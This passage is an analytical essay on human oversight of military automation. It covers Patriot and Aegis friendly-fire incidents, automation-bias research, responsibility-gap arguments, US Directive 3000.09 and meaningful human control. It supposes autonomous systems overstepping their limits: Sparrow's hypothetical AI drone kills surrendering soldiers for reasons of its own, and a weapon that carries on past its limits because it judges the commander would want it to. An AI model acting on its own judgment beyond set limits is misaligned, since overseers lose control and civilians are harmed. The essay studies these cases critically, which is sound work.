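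A crew cannot ignore alarms even if four in five are false, because the fifth might be a missile that kills them, so they need a second, independent source of information. Suppose a further check clears 99 of every 100 friendly aircraft that the classifier has flagged and never clears a real missile. The average number of false alarms for each real missile then falls from four to 0.04, and 96 per cent of the remaining alarms are real. The Tornado's transponder and the battery's link to headquarters could have supplied such checks, but neither was working properly.

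### Bainbridge, Parasuraman and Riley

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns for the Army and traced them to two failures. Patriot's developers had automated control functions without thinking enough about the job left to the operators, and the Army had trusted the automation without good grounds. Crews who had once controlled engagements now mainly monitored the system, and drills had not taught them when to doubt it. Hawley wanted training that built real expertise, because operators need to understand how the system classifies tracks to recognise a doubtful classification.

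The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A designer who considers people unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever nobody knew how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people cannot effectively monitor a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Taking over also gets harder as the machine improves, because operators get less practice and their skills fade, while the abnormal situations that require them to step in demand more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

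She also argued that when a computer uses more data than a person can handle, or works faster, the person checking its decisions cannot repeat its reasoning in time and can only judge whether the result is plausible. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado could not have recalculated the classification in a minute. They might have asked whether Iraq was likely to have such a missile, or whether friendly aircraft were due to land nearby, but their training had not prepared them for such questions and they lacked a full picture of the airspace.

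In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is overreliance, as when an operator stops monitoring or accepts a wrong output. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, often after too many false alarms. Abuse is the introduction of automation by designers or managers without regard for its effect on human performance. The Patriot crews' trust was misuse, but Hawley puts much of the blame on abuse by the developers and the Army. The distinction affects the remedy, because telling crews to be more suspicious may reduce misuse, but if four alarms in five are false, it may also lead them to disregard the real one.

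The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to match. An extra approval step alone would probably achieve little. Kahn and colleagues report that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, so a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. One researcher they quote argued that a semi-automatic system becomes fully automatic in practice when its staff lack proper training.

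Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, concludes more broadly that placing a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security, and that human control sometimes makes matters worse. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. But that computer does a narrow task under conditions its designers know well, while a Patriot battery may face conditions its designers did not expect, as it did in 2003.

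### Two services with similar machines

Kahn and colleagues trace the difference between Patriot and Aegis crews to the habits of their services. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. Critics said Army training consisted of rote drills and neglected judgment. Kahn and colleagues think Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War added to the crews' trust. According to NBC News Clone, the military and Raytheon claimed success rates of up to 80 per cent in that war, but Congress's auditors later found that Patriot had intercepted no more than four of 47 Iraqi missiles.

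On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty and advised them to send as many aircraft as possible to investigate a contact that did not reply. If time was short, it told them to assume the contact was an enemy. A hurried Navy crew would therefore have treated an unresponsive aircraft much as the Patriot crew treated the Tornado.

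Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules and training can push its crews towards trusting a machine or towards overriding it, and that neither tendency prevents accidents. Their comparison of the Army and the Navy cannot establish which tendency is safer, because it rests on a handful of accidents, including the disputed case of the Vincennes, and because a battery waiting for ballistic missiles does a different job from a ship in crowded waters. It does explain why Army and Navy crews could behave differently with similar equipment.

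### The Gettysburg in 2024

On 22 December 2024 an Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed Yemeni movement, had just attacked the carrier group with drones and anti-ship missiles. The cruiser's crew mistook two jets returning to the carrier for more anti-ship missiles and fired one interceptor at each. The first jet's two airmen ejected before the interceptor hit. The second interceptor missed by one or two aircraft lengths. The crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

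According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the investigation found repeated faults in the identification system and in Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions. A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar, and the cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed. A Navy officer told reporters that software faults affected how Aegis worked with identification equipment on many ships, not only on cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

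There were also many human failures. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared on their system as "unknown". They also wrongly believed that Link 16 and the identification system were working. Reports of the faults had not gone up the chain of command, and the sailors on watch did not know about them. The cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and it had taken no part in planning that day's mission. For almost five minutes after the first reports that the ship was firing at friendly aircraft, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire.

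The Gettysburg's captain made the decision to fire, and investigators judged it wrong given all the information available to him. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites a lack of joint training, forceful backup on the cruiser and cohesion in the carrier group. It does not mention the software, which was part of the cause because a working identification system would have identified the jets correctly. Unlike Patriot's software in 2003, however, the cruiser's software did not label the jets as missiles, and the crew reached that conclusion themselves.

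Both accidents involved the error of treating silence as evidence of an enemy. Suppose enemy missiles never answer identification queries and one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to answer because of a fault. Silence then multiplies the odds of an enemy rather than a friend by 100. If half of all friendly replies fail to get through, silence only doubles those odds. The sailors could judge what silence meant only if they knew how well the equipment was working. The 1991 manual had warned Navy crews about this kind of fault, but the Navy's tradition of doubting its equipment did not prevent the error aboard the Gettysburg.

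### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected successfully. Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the Congressional Research Service also lists the three as friendly-fire losses.

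Those official accounts establish who fired but do not distinguish software faults from human ones. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the pilot of one Kuwaiti F/A-18 misidentified all three aircraft and fired three missiles. Kuwaiti forces were on high alert after drone attacks and had declared the F-15Es hostile when the jets appeared on radar. Up in the Sky's *Drie Amerikaanse F-15’s verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (2026) reports that investigators were also examining whether ground-based systems had played a part, and mentions speculation about a failed identification system or poor communication with ground control. The case resembles those of 2003 if the pilot acted on a hostile label from the ground, but it was an ordinary human mistake if he identified the aircraft himself.

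## Human control and responsibility, 2004 to 2023

Investigators of the Tornado shootdown knew which crew had fired, but no one faced discipline. In the same years, philosophers asked whether more capable machines would make such outcomes routine. They used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm and no one can fairly be held responsible.

### Matthias on machines that learn

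Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, wrote mostly about civilian machines. He started from the premise that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual divides this control between the operator and the manufacturer. The manual describes how the machine will behave, so an operator who uses the machine accepts the consequences of that behaviour, and the manufacturer is responsible for anything else. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

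A machine that learns while in use does not fit this division. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that photographs the ground it crosses, records how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. It drives into a hole, although the operator on Earth gave no command that led it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and free of mistakes, and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Some machines also learn by trial and error, so their developers have to allow errors.

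Human supervision does not always help, because a machine may have more information than its supervisor or act too quickly for the supervisor to intervene. Matthias did not think society would give up such machines, since simpler ones could not do the same work. He concluded that moral practice and the law would have to change.

His argument is strongest for machines that go on learning after delivery. A developer can instead train a neural network, freeze it and then test it. This restores only part of the manual's function, because people can find out what the network has learned only by observing how it behaves. Machines that do not learn can also surprise their users. Patriot's software in 2003 followed fixed criteria, but the crew still did not expect it to label a Tornado as a missile.

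Matthias did not think a manufacturer's performance guarantee, such as a promise that 97 per cent of its lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, could settle who was responsible for a particular failure. Several later replies depend on the view that such a guarantee can settle this.

### Sparrow's three candidates

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war in response to the US Army's plan for Future Combat Systems, a largely robotic force. In his central example, an uncrewed aircraft controlled by advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft recognizes that they are surrendering and kills them deliberately, for a reason of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

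Sparrow's main premise is that an army fights justly only if some person can answer for the deaths it causes. He argues that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided on their deaths and why. Courts also could not prosecute war crimes without a responsible person. He then considers three candidates for blame.

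The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices its programmers did not intend and could not predict. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate for responsibility, because officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and at some point punishing the officer becomes unfair.

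The remaining candidate for blame is the machine. Blaming something implies that it could be punished, and punishment requires something that can suffer in a way that people would take seriously. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but not mature enough to bear the blame. An army that uses these machines must either hold no one responsible for some deaths or punish officers for decisions they did not make.

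Sparrow conceded that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a time, but he expected armies to abandon the rule. Combat would become too fast for human decisions, enemies would attack the radio links, and a country that dropped the rule would gain an advantage over those that kept it. He also saw that approval might not be enough, because a pilot whose software labels other aircraft as friend or foe depends on those labels even when the pilot decides whether to fire. The Patriot crews had been in that position four years earlier.

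The surrender example requires a machine that understands the situation and acts on its own reasons. None of the weapons in Sparrow's survey could do that, and he treated existing weapons as comparable to artillery. Sparrow was therefore warning about a possible future machine, and a weapon that makes an ordinary recognition error needs a separate analysis.

### An error nobody predicted

Suppose a colonel sends autonomous munitions to search a valley for rocket launchers. The developer has tested the recognition software on 1,000 civilian vehicles without a mistake, lawyers have approved the weapon, and the colonel keeps to every limit in its manual. One munition mistakes the irrigation pipes on a farm lorry for launch tubes, an error nobody involved had foreseen, and kills the driver.

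The most common reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that whoever deploys a weapon is responsible for its foreseeable effects. Himmelreich (2019) argues that the case for a responsibility gap wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. The colonel could not steer the munition away from the lorry, but could have saved the driver by not launching it. This establishes one kind of control but not blame, because someone who lends a car to a careful friend could also have prevented the friend's accident, yet is not to blame for it.

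Blame also depends on what the colonel could have known. If the software wrongly attacks a share *p* of civilian vehicles, its chance of making no mistake in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.3 per cent, it would pass 1,000 tests without a mistake about 5 per cent of the time, so the clean result does not firmly rule out a rate that high. If 500 civilian vehicles cross the valley during the search, that rate would mean 1.5 wrongful attacks on average. The real risk could be higher if the test vehicles did not resemble local traffic.

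The colonel is answerable for taking the risk that the software might mistake something for a launcher, because that risk was foreseeable even if the pipes were not. If the valley was full of farm traffic and a drone operator could have checked each target, the decision was probably reckless. If the road was almost empty and the launchers were firing on a town, the decision may have been justified, and then the colonel is responsible for it but not to blame.

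In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) develop this distinction and reject Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers, because the adults who arm the children are plainly responsible for the killings. Letting a learner drive unsupervised is negligent for the same reason, and people who deploy an almost competent machine are not excused either.

Simpson and Müller do accept a narrower responsibility gap, which they explain using the example of a bridge. Engineers design the bridge for certain loads and weather, officials inspect it, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If a seven-tonne lorry brings down a bridge marked for five tonnes, the driver is to blame. If the cause is a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, because the money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. They call the required reliability the "tolerance level". If a weapon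 meets a justified tolerance level and everyone uses it properly, it may still kill a civilian without anyone being to blame.

To defend this conclusion, they ask whether imposing such a risk on civilians can be fair. They compare policies for a population of 20 million people, each of whom faces the same small risk of death at first:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
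| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Raise the risk for a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Reduce everyone's risk unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

Raising the risk for a minority saves more lives than reducing everyone's risk equally, but it sacrifices some people's safety for the benefit of others. Reducing risk unequally makes nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can resemble an unequal reduction, because the soldiers who stay at home face no risk and enemy civilians face less risk than human troops would have caused. Simpson and Müller require that the weapons endanger civilians less than an all-human force would, and that the remaining risk be as low as technology allows.

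Checking the first condition requires comparing whole campaigns rather than single attacks, and including attacks that the army would not have made with human crews. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians half as often per attack as a crewed one, but its low cost leads the army to make three times as many attacks, the danger to civilians rises by 50 per cent.

A single accident also cannot show whether the weapon met its tolerance level. Simpson and Müller make the same point about an anti-malarial drug, because one patient's hallucinations do not show whether it harms more than the permitted share of patients. The driver's family would therefore need records of many attacks, and the army that carried out the attacks would hold those records.

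Such records could give machines an advantage over people. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, whereas an AI system can log the information it considered and the options it rejected. The Vincennes case supports part of this argument, because the ship's data tapes contradicted the crew's memories. But a log of a neural network's inputs and outputs would not necessarily explain why the network mistook pipes for launch tubes. The paper accepts that insufficient predictability is a serious ethical problem, and a log made during an attack cannot help anyone predict beforehand what the system will do.

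Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that some of the remaining disagreement repeats an older dispute over how much responsibility depends on reactions such as resentment and gratitude. The driver's family may reasonably want an explanation, an apology and compensation from the army, even if no individual deserves punishment.

### Commanders, states and weapons reviews

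The colonel would probably not be criminally liable. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, and the colonel intended to destroy launchers. Command responsibility, the doctrine that makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes, does not fit well either. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) explains that it applies only to superiors who knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and neither stopped nor punished it. A munition has no criminal intent, so it commits no crime for the colonel to prevent. Human Rights Watch thought that punishing programmers or manufacturers would be unreasonable in most cases, because they might not have intended or foreseen the harm.

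This limit existed before autonomous weapons. A pilot who bombs a farm lorry through an honest and reasonable mistake does not normally commit a war crime either. The colonel's legal position would change, however, if more reports of burning farm lorries came in and the colonel kept launching the same munitions into the same valley, because the error would no longer be unforeseen. The colonel could then be directly liable for the decision to attack, without any need to treat the weapon as a subordinate.

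Under the law of state responsibility, a state owes reparation if its armed forces break international law, whether or not any individual is found guilty. The driver's family still may not get a hearing. Someone must show that the attack broke a legal duty, such as the duty to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and few courts can compel a state to respond. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

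Both forms of responsibility apply after the harm, but a legal review comes before it. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. Reviewers could, for example, have limited approval of the colonel's munition to areas without farm traffic. But governments review their own weapons, usually in secret, and an approval may lose its value when developers change the software or commanders use the weapon somewhere unlike its test range.

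### The moral crumple zone

If the law and public opinion demand a responsible person, they may blame the wrong one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

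One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly an aircraft whose instruments gave conflicting readings. They stalled it and did not recover. The pilots made errors, but engineers and managers had designed the handover and decided how much pilots practiced flying by hand. As Bainbridge had predicted, the automation left people with the hardest part of the job and little preparation for it.

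Not all military accidents follow Elish's pattern. Investigators found no negligence by the crews in the Tornado and Vincennes shootdowns. The Gettysburg case comes closer, because the Navy relieved the captain and left the software faults out of its official summary. However, he had more control over the decision than the people Elish describes.

The danger grows when a rule requires a person to approve an attack but does not enable them to judge the target. Suppose a lieutenant has ten seconds to confirm each of the colonel's attacks, using a blurred image on which the software has already drawn a red box. After the lorry burns, an inquiry can name the lieutenant as the person who pressed the button. This formally closes the responsibility gap, but the lieutenant was no better able than the colonel to recognise the pipes.

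### US Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its own rules in November 2012, in Directive 3000.09, and revised them in January 2023. The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and attacking targets, not by the sophistication of their software. These classes determine which projects need senior officials' approval in addition to the ordinary weapons review.

| Class | The operator's part | Senior review under the 2023 version |
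|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects individual targets or specific groups of targets. The weapon may then home in by itself | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can watch the weapon select and attack targets, and can stop it | Required, with exemptions for certain defensive uses against objects |
| Autonomous without supervision | Activates the weapon and need not intervene again | Required, except for non-lethal, non-physical attacks on equipment, such as some jamming |

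The main defensive exemption covers occupied bases and vehicles facing attacks that leave very little time to respond, or saturation attacks, in which more weapons arrive at once than the defenders can handle one by one. It applies to a supervised Phalanx gun that shoots at missiles but not to a gun that selects people as targets. The 2023 version added an exemption for supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or unguided munitions.

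For weapons that need the senior review, three officials must approve the project before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second review takes place before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report these waivers and any changes to the directive.

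The directive requires developers to test weapons under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. Changes to the system, including those that result from machine learning, require new testing. This rule addresses part of Matthias's argument, because a weapon that altered its own behaviour in the field would no longer be the one the Pentagon had tested. The directive also requires operator training and displays that operators can readily understand.

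The directive sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. A 2018 US government paper explained that the appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within one weapon. Human judgment can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The colonel exercised such judgment by choosing the valley and the time, though nobody selected the lorry as a target.

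This flexibility suits real weapons better than a single rule. Requiring a person to approve every shot from a Phalanx might leave the ship undefended. But because the standard depends so heavily on circumstances, outsiders cannot easily tell when the Pentagon has broken it. The classes also leave room for dispute. An operator who selects "the vehicles in that convoy" has chosen a specific group, but the more loosely operators may describe a group, the more of the selection they leave to the weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon does not need the senior review even if its operator relies entirely on the software's labels, as a Patriot crew might.

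Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. An order to revise the directive reopened the question that year.

In February 2023 the US government also proposed principles for other countries, in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 40 governments had endorsed it by the end of that year. Its measures include legal reviews, testing, oversight by senior officials, and training that helps personnel avoid automation bias. The declaration is broader than the directive because it covers military AI in general, including decision-support software. It is also weaker, since it is not legally binding and has no means of enforcement.

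### Meaningful human control

In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group named after the rule on weapons reviews, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The British government had said that its weapons would always remain under human control, and the group wanted to know what that promise included. "Meaningful" was meant to exclude cases in which someone presses a button but cannot judge the target.

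The phrase spread faster than agreement on its meaning. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier surveys to list four elements that definitions of the phrase tend to share. Operators need training and clear information about the weapon and its surroundings. They also need a way to intervene, and enough time to understand what is happening before they do so. Developers must make the system predictable and reliable. A framework of accountability must cover the system from design to retirement.

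The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the idea more precisely in 2018. They used the same general theory of control and responsibility that Matthias had cited, but applied it to how designers might prevent a responsibility gap. They proposed two conditions, which they called tracking and tracing.

Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. The colonel had a reason to destroy rocket launchers and a reason to spare farmers. The munition responded to the shape of a load, which usually indicated a rocket launcher, but it behaved the same way when the tubes were harmless. It therefore failed to track the colonel's reasons in this case.

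The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. A colonel who took 1,000 error-free tests as proof that the munition could not err would not meet this condition. A colonel might meet it if they understood the remaining risk, had the authority to refuse it and accepted responsibility for the result.

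Neither condition requires a person to watch the weapon at the moment of attack. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode may satisfy both on the open sea, because almost everything that meets its criteria there is a missile and the officer who switches it on knows its limits. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado was in the loop, but the system's software did not distinguish a descending friendly aircraft from a missile, and the crew's training had not taught them to look for that error. On this account, a person's position in the loop is therefore a poor measure of control.

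It is hard to decide how much tracking is enough. No weapon responds correctly to every morally relevant fact. A shell cannot turn away from a child who runs into its path, so a standard that required perfect tracking would prohibit ordinary artillery. If the standard allows some failures, people still have to agree on an acceptable rate, which brings back Simpson and Müller's question about tolerance levels. Tracking and tracing do not determine that rate, though they help engineers and officers find weaknesses before a weapon is used.

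### The proposal for meaningful human command

By 2026 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons was using a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Hepworth and colleagues, based mainly in Australia, want to replace control with "meaningful human command", a term they credit to Devitt (2023). Devitt proposed that commanders specify in advance what a machine may do in various situations, much as patients leave instructions for their future medical care.

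Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, a practice with Prussian origins in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation and its limits, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. They argue that close human control defeats the purpose of autonomy because it slows decisions and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. In their view, the commander should instead set the intent, the acceptable risk and the occasions on which the machine must report back.

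They illustrate this with a fictional ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly concealed one. The vehicle must notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour on its own. The commander approves the decision when the news arrives, and the soldier reaches surgery.

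The proposal describes a real problem, since nobody can steer a machine through a broken radio link. But its contrast with meaningful human control depends partly on reading "control" narrowly. Hepworth and colleagues themselves say that control need not mean remote steering, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions do not require constant intervention. A commander who understands a machine's limits and sets suitable boundaries might satisfy both.

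Mission command also relies on qualities that machines lack. Commanders give human subordinates freedom because they have trained together, share an understanding of the purpose and can hold one another to account. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not apply to machines, and they judge that shared understanding, commander's intent and disciplined initiative apply only partly. A machine that exceeds an order cannot explain the decision and face a court martial as a lieutenant can, so responsibility has to return to the people who deployed it.

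They answer that a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment, and that military units already have rules for holding their members accountable. Matthias and Sparrow would accept that such a chain exists, but they ask whether anyone in it had enough knowledge and control to deserve blame. Spreading accountability across a unit could make that person harder to find. Hepworth and colleagues also doubt that people can always predict what an AI system will do, and would shape its choices with constraints and preferences instead of relying on prediction. In the colonel's case, that would help only if somebody had thought of a constraint that protected lorries carrying pipes.

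The choice of example also matters. The commander could approve the detour afterwards because the soldier was still alive and the vehicle could have turned back, but approving an attack after the missile has hit is useless. A weapon that lost contact, exceeded its limits and carried on because it judged that the commander would want it to would also fail to meet Directive 3000.09, which requires it to break off or ask an operator first.

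## Human-machine teaming becomes strategy, 2014–2025

In November 2014, two years after issuing Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon launched what it soon called the Third Offset Strategy. Quencez (2016) described its purpose as countering the erosion of American technological superiority. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work ran the effort and made human-machine teaming its central idea.

### The lost lead in precision weapons

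An offset strategy compensates for an opponent's advantage without matching it tank for tank. In the 1950s the United States relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to deter larger Soviet forces in Europe. The threat to use them became hard to believe once the Soviet Union had a comparable nuclear arsenal. In the 1970s the Pentagon therefore turned to precise conventional weapons and to the sensors and communications that direct them.

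Precision gives a large advantage while only one side has it. If a guided missile hits its target half the time and an unguided rocket hits once in 100 shots, the side with guided missiles needs two shots per target on average, and the other side needs 100. When both sides have guided missiles, the advantage disappears, and the side that fights closer to home can bring up more missiles.

Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, told a Washington audience that Russia and China were spending heavily to reach this parity. He admitted the Pentagon had been slow to respond because it had spent 14 years fighting in the Middle East. In a war with either country, American forces would have to cross an ocean under missile fire as dense and accurate as their own and then fight an equally well-equipped enemy, facing cyber attacks and jamming throughout. Work saw an early version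 of such a war in eastern Ukraine, where commanders reported artillery hitting them within minutes of using their radios.

### Work's five elements

After 18 months of reviews, Work presented five kinds of technology that he expected to restore the American lead.

| Element | What it covers | An example from Work |
|---|---|---|
| Learning systems | Software that finds patterns in data or reacts faster than a person can | Jamming equipment that works out a response to an unfamiliar radar signal during the flight |
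| Human-machine collaboration | Decision support | The F-35 fighter's helmet, which shows the pilot a single picture built from the aircraft's sensor data |
| Assisted human operations | Equipment that helps people do physical or routine tasks | Wearable electronics and head-up displays for infantry |
| Combat teaming | Crewed and uncrewed vehicles that operate together | The Army's Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone |
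| Networked semi-autonomous weapons | Weapons that exchange data and withstand jamming and cyber attack | A version of the Small Diameter Bomb that works without GPS |

In 1983, DARPA had wanted a similar ability to adapt, but through rules that troops could read and edit. A learning system could respond within the same flight, though its crew might not be able to tell why it responded that way.

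Work also described how the elements would fit together. Seven missiles attack a group of warships, and one flies high to observe the defences. It detects something not in its library and reports it over the network. A learning system then proposes a software change, and if the mission commander approves it, the next seven missiles fly with the altered software. The commander can decide between salvos, which allows far more time than a ship's crew has to respond to an incoming missile. Work acknowledged that many people in the Pentagon doubted they could protect such a network from attack.

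In Brussels the following April, Work promised that humans would always make the decisions on lethal force, "period" (*Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*). He then described a defence against 60 incoming missiles, which no person could sort out in time. There, he said, the human would make the decision and the machine would do what its programmers had told it. This fits a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, but it stretches the word "decision" to include switching a system on.

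### The chess argument

Work borrowed his main argument for teaming from chess. Pellerin (2015), in *Work Details the Future of War at Army Defense College*, reported his claim that a person with a machine "always beats a machine". Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* (2015) recounts the evidence he gave later that year. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but in 2005 two amateurs with three personal computers won a tournament against supercomputers and grandmasters. Chess players call such a combination a "centaur", after the mythical creature, half human and half horse.

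The amateurs, American club players Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, entered an online "freestyle" event open to any mixture of people and computers. They ran several chess programs, compared the suggestions and looked more closely at positions where the programs disagreed. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good method had beaten strong players with a worse one. In retelling the story, Work left out that the grandmasters could use computers too. The result therefore supports the claim that method matters more than it supports a general rule that human-machine pairs beat machines.

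Chess programs kept improving. By the late 2010s a person who overruled the best of them usually chose a worse move, and in 2017 an unaided program won a freestyle tournament. Suppose a machine gets a share *a* of decisions right, and a person corrects a share *c* of its errors but wrongly overrules a share *w* of its right answers. The pair is then right in *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c* of all cases, and it beats the machine alone only if *c*/*w* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). That threshold rises as the machine improves, so a person who once helped can later make the pair less accurate than the machine alone.

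Suppose the person corrects half of the machine's errors and spoils 5 per cent of its right answers:

| Machine alone | Person and machine |
|---|---|
| 70% right | 81.5% right |
| 90% right | 90.5% right |
| 99% right | 94.6% right |
| 99.9% right | 95.0% right |

The person is equally skilled in every row. But when the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, overruling it corrects more errors than it introduces only if the person is more than 99 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one.

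Whether the centaur argument applies to war depends mainly on what information the person has that the machine lacks. A chess program has complete information about the board, the rules never change, and it can train by playing itself millions of times. A targeting program may detect a column of lorries but have no information about an agreement both sides made that morning to let refugees leave by that road. An officer who knows about the agreement can correct an error that more computing would not reveal. Work made a similar point when he warned that automated systems rely on old data while a thinking enemy keeps changing strategy.

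The person also needs time and an independent way to check the machine's output. Cramton and Stephen could compare several programs before each move, but the command centre that misidentified Lieutenant White's aircraft in 2003 could compare only two batteries, which ran the same software.

Some errors are also worse than others, but the table counts them all equally. An army may reasonably accept missing some launchers to avoid attacking one bus. It could then keep a person to veto doubtful attacks, even if the person and machine together make more errors than the machine alone.

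Another chess result casts doubt on whether human-machine teaming can give one side an advantage, as the strategy intends. In 1998 Kasparov beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. A month later they drew 3–3 when each used a computer. Kasparov thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. If Russia and China can buy similar software, teaming may improve everyone's forces without restoring an American lead.

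Work accepted that commercial companies were developing most of the technology and that rivals would copy it quickly. He hoped American troops would provide an advantage because he thought they showed more initiative than those of authoritarian states. Paul Scharre, by then at the think tank Work had once led, agreed that training and doctrine were harder to copy than software, but he told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon's main disadvantage was its slow bureaucracy.

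### The Defense Science Board's 2016 study

Work had asked the Pentagon's scientific advisers to assess the technology. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) concluded that the Pentagon had to adopt autonomy faster, partly because adversaries could buy it too. Of its 26 recommendations, eleven concerned how the Pentagon designs, tests and manages autonomous systems, ten proposed demonstrations, and five set harder research problems.

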